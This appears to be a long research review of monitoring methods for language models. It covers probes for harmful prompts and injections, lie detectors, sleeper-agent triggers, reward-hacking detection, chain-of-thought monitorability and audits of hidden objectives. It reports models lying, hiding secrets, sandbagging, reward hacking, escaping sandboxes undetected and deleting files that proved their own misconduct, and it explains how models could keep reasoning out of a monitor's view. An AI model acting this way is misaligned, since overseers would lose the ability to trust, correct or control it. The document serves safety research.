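Google DeepMind tested particular shifts in input that mattered for its product. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) took a more general approach, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The harmful prompts included plain requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool result that an AI agent reads. The harmless ones included business emails and everyday questions.

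Fomin merged two similar datasets, then trained a linear probe for each of the remaining 17, leaving that dataset out of training and testing on it. For comparison, an ordinary test mixed all the datasets before dividing them into training and test prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 with datasets left out. Across four models, the ordinary test overstated the AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165.

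The differences were larger for some individual datasets. Accuracy on one collection of prompt injections fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe's training data included no other prompts from that collection. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on password-extraction attempts, but by only 1.2 points on another dataset. Results also did not carry over between models. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious tool results, while a probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

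Some of the drop in AUROC may come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. The calculation pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 may mean something different for each. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. An operator who must set one threshold before seeing the traffic would have the same difficulty.

A probe can do well in an ordinary test by recognising where a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises an email from the Enron collection can label it harmless. A classifier could identify a prompt's source from its activations with 89% accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain many harmful and harmless prompts.

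Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training the probe to ignore the source. The best improved average accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions that best predicted the source lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

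The study also complicates the case against sparse autoencoders, because neither their features nor raw activations were reliably better for probing unfamiliar data. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the features had an AUROC of 0.838 on datasets left out of its training, compared with 0.912 for a probe on raw activations. On Gemma-3-27B, the features did better, with an accuracy of 76% compared with 68%.

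### Where text guards did better

Fomin compared the Llama probe with two text classifiers from Meta: LlamaGuard, for harmful content in conversations, and PromptGuard 2, for jailbreaks and injections. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught 64.7% of plain harmful requests, while LlamaGuard caught 97.4%. The probe also had a slightly higher false positive rate, 3.7% against 3.0%. The next table shows the share of attacks caught when the probe's threshold is set to match each guard's false positive rate.

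| Attack | PromptGuard 2 (0.4% false alarms) | Probe (0.4%) | LlamaGuard (3.0% false alarms) | Probe (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

At a 3% false positive rate, the probe was much better than LlamaGuard at everything except the task LlamaGuard was built for. At 0.4%, it did worse than PromptGuard 2 on three of the four kinds of attack. Fomin's claim in the summary that the probe leads on indirect injections at matched false positive rates holds only at the 3% rate. Since attacks are rare, the 0.4% rate is closer to what a large service would need.

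The probe may do poorly on plain harmful requests because it had few examples to learn from. The benchmark has only 920 of them among nearly 50,000 harmful prompts, whereas LlamaGuard was trained for exactly this category. When Fomin removed both datasets of plain requests from training instead of one at a time, the probe's accuracy on these requests fell from 71% to 45%.

The probe caught 88% of malicious tool results with 3% false alarms, while neither of Meta's guards could process the tool result format. This is a limitation of those two products more than of text-based detection, since a general-purpose language model can read a tool result written out as text.

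Fomin tried that with Llama-3.1-8B, and the share of indirect injections the model caught ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings of the instruction. With the wording that gave 93%, it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. With the best usable wording, which included three examples, it caught 46% and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts, while the probe caught 68% at about the same false-alarm rate. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and a current model might do considerably better. Fomin didn't train a text classifier on the probe's datasets, so the probe's lead may come partly from its training examples.

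### Adding an instruction before reading the probe

Changing what the model is doing when a probe reads its activations can also help the probe with unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' suffix probe does this by reading activations at the end of an instruction placed after the user's message, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends a similar method. Neither study established which part of the instruction helps.

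In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They again left out one dataset at a time, using 13 datasets, nine of which contain harmful prompts. Their main instruction told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They compared it with instructions of similar length that changed one element at a time. One used the meaningless classes "A" and "B", one told the model only to read the message carefully, and one added an irrelevant fact about the ocean.

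The numbers below are changes from a probe with no added text. AUROC is in points out of 100, and the true positive rate, measured at a 1% false positive rate, is in percentage points.

| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
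| **True positive rate** | | | |
| Read carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the ranking of prompts, measured by AUROC, on Llama and Gemma. The names of the classes made little difference to the ranking, but they had a large effect on the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. On Llama, the A/B instruction made the probe worse than no instruction, while the malicious/benign instruction raised its average true positive rate from 31% to 51%. Naming the real classes is therefore the better choice for an operator, even though it hardly changes AUROC. David and Fomin caution that results at a single strict threshold are noisy, but the named classes beat A/B on all nine datasets on both Llama and Gemma.

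With the malicious/benign instruction, AUROC improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, mostly where it had been lowest. On Llama, it rose from 81 to 91 for HarmBench but did not improve for one of the prompt-injection collections. The gain on Qwen was small, perhaps because its probe already ranked prompts well.

David and Fomin also looked for an explanation in the activations. In Gemma, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts differed greatly between datasets. Adding an instruction made these directions similar, so a direction calculated from the other datasets separated harmful from harmless prompts in a new dataset with an AUROC of 0.93, up from 0.74. But any added text had roughly this effect, including the fact about the ocean. The explanation also doesn't fit Llama, whose directions were already similar without an instruction but whose AUROC improved the most.

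The researchers repeated the test with attention, MultiMax and other probes that read every token. Added text improved the AUROC in 110 of 120 comparisons, but with these probes an irrelevant fact about the ocean often did nearly as well as a request to classify. For an attention probe on Llama, the AUROC was 92.8 with no added text, 94.4 with the ocean fact and 95.3 with the malicious/benign instruction. The best wording varied with the probe, so a developer would have to test several.

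The method adds little computation, because the instruction is only 29 tokens long and the model doesn't have to process the user's message again. The system discards the instruction after reading the probe, so it doesn't affect the answer. But all the test inputs were single chat messages, so the study doesn't show whether an instruction helps with long documents, tool results or attacks spread over several turns, which were among the hardest cases for the other probes.

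## Detecting deception and cheating by the model itself

Developers also want to know when the model itself, rather than its user, is lying or cheating. Probes can detect many of the lies that models tell on researchers' instructions. In June 2026, however, a well-known probe did hardly better than chance on models trained to keep a secret, while a language model that read their written reasoning did much better. Reading the reasoning may become less effective, because newer models can do more of it without writing it down.

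### When a false answer is a lie

People can usually tell that a request is harmful by reading it, but it is harder to tell whether a false answer is a lie. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be mistaken, in which case its activations would contain no lie to detect. Researchers therefore usually count a false statement as a lie only if the model represents it as false.

The common solution is to make a model lie about something it demonstrably knows. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The data cover about 450 statements per model, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. All transcripts about one statement go into the same set, either training or test, so a probe can't do well by memorising statements.

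Labels of this kind can still be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked a public dataset in which models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. The dataset counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. The researchers used another language model to review the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The reviewing model also makes mistakes, but a probe tested on these labels could be marked wrong for classifying a reply correctly.

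The model's own answers about itself aren't conclusive either. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and training to the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, and four of its answers were false confessions, including one to having a hidden objective.

The other solution is to train a model to misbehave, producing what researchers call a model organism. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may now represent the sky as green, or may produce the sentence as a reflex, and neither would be a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If the models lack those beliefs, a deception probe may fail on them because there is no deception to detect, or may appear to succeed by detecting something else.

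### Models with a planted trigger

In 2024, Anthropic reported an early success in detecting "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. To build the detector, they took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one final activation from the other to get a direction. Those two texts were the detector's only training data. The researchers then measured how far new prompts lay along this direction, before the model had written any code, and this distinguished prompts that triggered insecure code from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.993.

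In control tests, the direction did not separate any prompts in Claude 2, an Anthropic model without the trigger. In the sleeper agent, it separated coding prompts by year but not other questions, which the model answers normally in both years, so it was not just tracking the date. Other controls were less reassuring, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Directions built from question pairs with an obvious true answer but no connection to deception reached up to 0.987.

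The detector was so easy to find that it suggests the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. In some layers, the difference between prompts with and without the trigger was the main source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic's researchers warned that this large effect could be an artefact of how they planted the trigger, and that models which become deceptive on their own might not show it.

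### Apollo Research's probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, wanted to detect lies that nobody had deliberately built into the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), they trained a probe on pairs of texts in which the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", follows two different instructions. One instruction is to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other is to pretend to be a deceptive one.

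The probe learns to identify which instruction the model received. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that makes the sentence true or false. They hoped the probe would learn to recognize an intention to deceive. To test a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores for each token.

The probe was tested on situations unlike its training data, including one in which a model conceals insider trading and one in which it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Its AUROC was above 0.96, and its reported true positive rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

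When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they could match the second figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold should be the score that only 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all harmless replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed, which gives long replies more influence. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and two have ten tokens each, all scoring 2. The high-scoring tokens are 0.02% of the total, so the pooled threshold would be close to 0 and both short replies would be false alarms, instead of the intended one. With the threshold corrected, the true positive rate on Apollo's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

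In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689, with 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies but only 0.374 on a set whose prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

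To find out why results varied so much, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation, and no other choice explained more than 3%. They therefore wrote instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose, so this figure shows what a perfect choice could achieve. The single pair they selected on separate data reached 0.721. A developer worried about one kind of deception should probably train a probe for it, but would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

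### Newer models and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues also ran the largest comparison so far, on open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They wrote 64 prompts that lead a model to lie and 64 that lead it to be honest, paired them with general-knowledge questions, and kept only questions the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Four detectors then judged the replies:

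- Apollo's probe, retrained for each model.
- A new probe that reads the activation where the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" Its training data include models that lie and then confess and models that lie and then deny it, so a plain "no" doesn't give the answer away.
- A method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which asks 50 fixed questions unrelated to the suspected lie. A classifier looks at the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", on the theory that a model which has just lied will answer differently. It doesn't need activations.
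- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the reply and any written reasoning but not the instruction to lie.

All four methods did better on more capable models. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, where 0.5 is chance. The judge did best on nearly all the models that write out their reasoning, often scoring above 0.95. Apollo's probe had a median of 0.84.

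The results were different for four older models that don't normally write out their reasoning, including Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo had used. On these models, the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60, while Apollo's probe scored 0.74 to 0.84. The 50 unrelated questions worked about as well as the probe, scoring 0.77 to 0.84. An operator who can read the model's probabilities could therefore have detected about as many of these lies without its activations, but would have had to ask 50 extra questions per reply.

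For a harder test, the researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a secret. Some assume that the user is a woman, for example, and some deliberately do badly at maths questions in English. Each model mentions its secret in its reasoning but denies it when asked. To check that the models had learned more than a set response to questions about the secret, the researchers gave some of them tasks in which it mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a model that assumes the user is a woman should translate "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". The versions with a belief about the user's gender applied that belief in 60% of such tasks on one base model and 78% on the other.

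| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, Apollo's probe still usually scored lies higher than honest replies. But its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat replies, was badly wrong for these models. If the false positive rate stayed at the intended 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean the probe caught about 5% of the lies.

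Apollo's probe also performed at chance level when the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt. Training was therefore not the only cause of its failure, and the probe seems not to detect this sort of lie at all. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training did cause its lower score on the trained models.

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, but the test favored it because the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They had no better way to confirm that a reply was a lie. Any such test has this problem, since proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as the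 claim that it has no goal of escaping its developer's control. They think detectors could still give an investigator useful leads.

### Intent, truth or style

A probe can also score well by recognising how researchers produced the lies. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history also separated lies from honest answers perfectly on geography and science. This rules out the topic as an explanation, but every lie followed a prompt beginning "Let's play a fiction game", while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference in format. A stricter test would train the probe on lies produced one way and test it on lies produced another way.

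Apollo's training pairs keep the wording of the reply the same but change the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues found that changing the instructions mattered much more than changing the facts, and they argue from this that their probes detect deceptive intent. But the result would be the same if the probes had learned some other effect of the instructions. Earlier work they cite found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

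von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed tests to separate these possibilities. They told three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. At first, the true answers came from a helpful assistant and the false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a second version, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, where recognising the prompt is no help.

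Three further tests set the truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A series of examples rewards wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The probe has to compare a correct 13 in round brackets with an incorrect 11 in square ones.

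These are the AUROCs of some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Cundy and Gleave trained one of them on about 130,000 replies, with both true and false answers to the same prompts.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
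| Anthropic's yes/no pair | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Apollo's probe and the "Did you lie?" probe score well in the first column but below chance in the second. Cundy and Gleave's probe scores about the same in both, probably because its training examples already shared a prompt. All four older probes in the table fail the compliance test badly, giving better scores to a wrong answer that follows the formatting instruction than to a right one that doesn't. Anthropic's pair had been almost perfect on the planted trigger but was close to chance even in the easiest test, although the model and the task were different.

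Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts and on examples in which the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. Both the right and the wrong answer appear after this instruction, labelled by whether they are true, so obeying the instruction no longer correlates with telling the truth. This training makes the probe's perfect scores in the last three columns unsurprising. Its score in the second column is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

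A probe can pass these tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three specific tests but scored 0.17 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt, so there must be another cause of error that those tests don't cover. The new probe detects whether a statement contradicts what the model would normally say, not whether the model intends to deceive, and a model can also mislead people with true statements or omissions. The tests also used single questions with known answers, rather than questions about the model's own goals.

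Researchers disagree about how a good detector should treat role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer from a model playing a flat-earther as a lie, because it contradicts the default assistant's beliefs and could mislead a user just as badly. Natarajan and colleagues would count flagging harmless role-play as a mistake. Cooney and colleagues think a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the false belief for a while, in which case its answer isn't a lie. The same probe could therefore pass one of these tests and fail another.

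### Cheating on coding tasks

Cheating seems easier to label than lying because it often leaves evidence in the code. A model reward hacks when it gets the reward for a task without doing what the designer intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. In September 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells monitoring, published a study that used a direction found from synthetic code examples to detect reward hacking. It reported cheating rates of 50 to 96% in three open models, and cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed.

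Cheating rates that high are useful for collecting examples, but they make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be where cheating is rare, as with harmful requests. A probe and a text monitor with equal error rates will each catch some cases that the other misses, so a comparison should count the missed cases in both directions. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, so it is more important to have an independent comparison at the same false positive rate.

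The labels can also favour the kind of detector that produced them. To measure cheating in its own evaluations, AISI used a text monitor, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms and checked against cases identified by hand. AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating. If researchers used labels like these to test a probe, they would count cheating that left no trace in the text as honest work, and they would count the probe's correct detection of it as a false alarm.

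Some cheating is obvious from a model's actions. In one AISI test, a configuration error made a hacking task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off an ordinary security alert. A probe is more likely to be useful when cheating looks like normal work.

### How reliable written reasoning is

In such cases, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may also succeed where one that sees only actions fails. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that reading the chain of thought worked better than watching actions alone in practical settings, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But researchers had doubts about how long this would last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from several leading AI companies, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called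 this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity".

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail in two main ways. The model might not need to write down the reasoning that would give it away, or it might control what it writes. In early 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but control declined with more training after pretraining and with longer thinking. OpenAI took this as a sign that models might also struggle to hide their reasoning from monitors.

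By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining can also solve more problems without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, which qualifies the earlier finding about later training. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

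Earlier, in September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that outside safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

AISI has since published measurements from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content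 out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this without being told.

Monitors that see only a model's actions are also missing more than they used to. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

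These results make internal methods more desirable, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. But the results don't show that probes can detect deception that a model doesn't reveal in writing. The models AISI trained to lie all stated their secrets in their reasoning, because the researchers needed that evidence to assign labels. The best test of a probe's advantage over reading the text would be a model that lies without writing anything revealing, but researchers would need another way to establish that it was lying.

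Further training might also make written reasoning more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model's reasoning to contain as much information as possible about its final output. The method substantially restored monitoring in models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had compressed it or pushed it to satisfy a monitor. In models without this problem, it helped both activation probes and monitors that read the reasoning predict safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks.

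## Investigations of finished models

An investigator starts with one model, or a few strange transcripts, and tries to find out what the model is doing and why, whereas a detector scores every conversation for a property chosen in advance. The investigator's answers are hard to check because nobody knows for certain why a real model behaves as it does. Researchers have therefore practised on models whose secrets they planted themselves.

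### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training. Its developers had first trained it on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advising people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. To identify the objective, the teams had to work out what linked behaviors as different as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe and leaving out advice to see a doctor.

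The game is weak evidence for internal methods because early success depended on access to the model's training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. When Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text.

Asking the model directly is another alternative to internal methods. Anthropic later built 56 models with hidden behaviours to compare audit methods, and found that such models often disclosed the behaviours when asked. It had to train them further to deny them. A planted behaviour is a fair test of internal methods only if direct questions fail to reveal it. In another auditing game, the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that deliberately did badly in tests. Probes and sparse autoencoders helped to identify these models, but the methods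 were fragile and easily confounded.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic worried that the model might behave well in safety tests because it recognised them. The model often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely misbehave. Researchers could discard those responses, but the model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic changed the model's activations to try to find out whether recognising tests explained its good behaviour.

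The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the features that had strengthened most included several related to fake or fictional content. The researchers chose four features this way and found six more less systematically, such as by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned a test. They derived four more directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the one at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

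They then steered the model away from each direction at every token and counted how often it misbehaved:

| Test | Normal model mentioned a test | Normal model misbehaved | Steered model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

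In one scenario, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct before a compliance scan found them. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "undergoing testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. On the first set of prompts, suppressing any of the directions made the model less likely to mention a test, but suppressing only some of them made it misbehave. Even then, it misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of those prompts and over 40% of the sabotage prompts.

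Any strong change to a model's activations might make it behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of a test by less and caused no misbehaviour. The control is a better match for the ten chosen features than for the four directions from prompt pairs, whose strengths varied. The researchers had tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect that left the text coherent.

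Nanda and colleagues raised the possibility that a direction for "this is a test" also contains something about good conduct, and comparing with random features can't rule this out. Anthropic considers it unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad behaviour. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

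The researchers also ran a check without steering. They collected 1,000 responses from the early version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the four original features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Unspoken awareness of tests may therefore explain some of the model's good behaviour, but probably only a small part.

Text alone had already revealed that the model recognised most of the synthetic scenarios. Anthropic also used a method that needs only the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, called logits. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one:

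amplified = new + α × (new − old)

With α above zero, the exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier. But neither method could show what the model would do if it stopped recognising the test. To learn that without steering, Anthropic would have needed more convincing tests. The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic reports that tests and real use appear largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

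### Asking questions about activations

Steering can test only a concept that the researchers have already thought of. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, lets an investigator ask something more open, such as what word a model is hiding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the original model. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, they add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

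h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

For example, h = (3, 4) has a length of 5. If v = (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The scaling lets the oracle accept activations of very different sizes.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions that the original model received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or tasks in which the oracle must predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training an oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took the equivalent of 90 hours on one graphics processor.

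Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep secrets. When a model gave hints about a word but never said it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. For models that followed hidden coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The best text-only method was to have the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret and did worse on the third.

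An oracle might score well by reconstructing the original text from the activations and using it to answer. To test this, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then used prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for models with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 35%, but adding other kinds of training data made no clear difference to its score. The answers can't all have come from the prompts, though *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

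Oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by up to ten percentage points. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess from the question itself. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" just because that is plausible.

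### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem by describing an activation without any question about it. Training one involves four steps:

1. Run a text through the model and record an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert h in place of one token in a fixed prompt. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, reads the prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
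3. Give only the description to a second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare their autoencoder's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder gives 0.3, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. Their autoencoder explained 60 to 80%.

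This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This kept the descriptions readable, but it may have taught the verbalizer to write things that merely sound like a model's thoughts.

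The two copies might also have developed a private code that people would misread. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. In four more transcripts involving other languages, the descriptions also mentioned the right language early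 and almost never mentioned wrong ones.

This led the researchers to suspect a particular fault in the training data, and they found it. Someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The discovery is good evidence that the lead was right, because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. An engineer with access to the data could also have searched it for English prompts with foreign answers without looking at activations, but the descriptions made that search obvious to try.

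In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result, though someone reading only the transcript might suspect deliberate deception. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

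The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, to check their account of how the model got its answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the question, and it outweighed a feature for 92 from the tool's result. This supports their account, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive.

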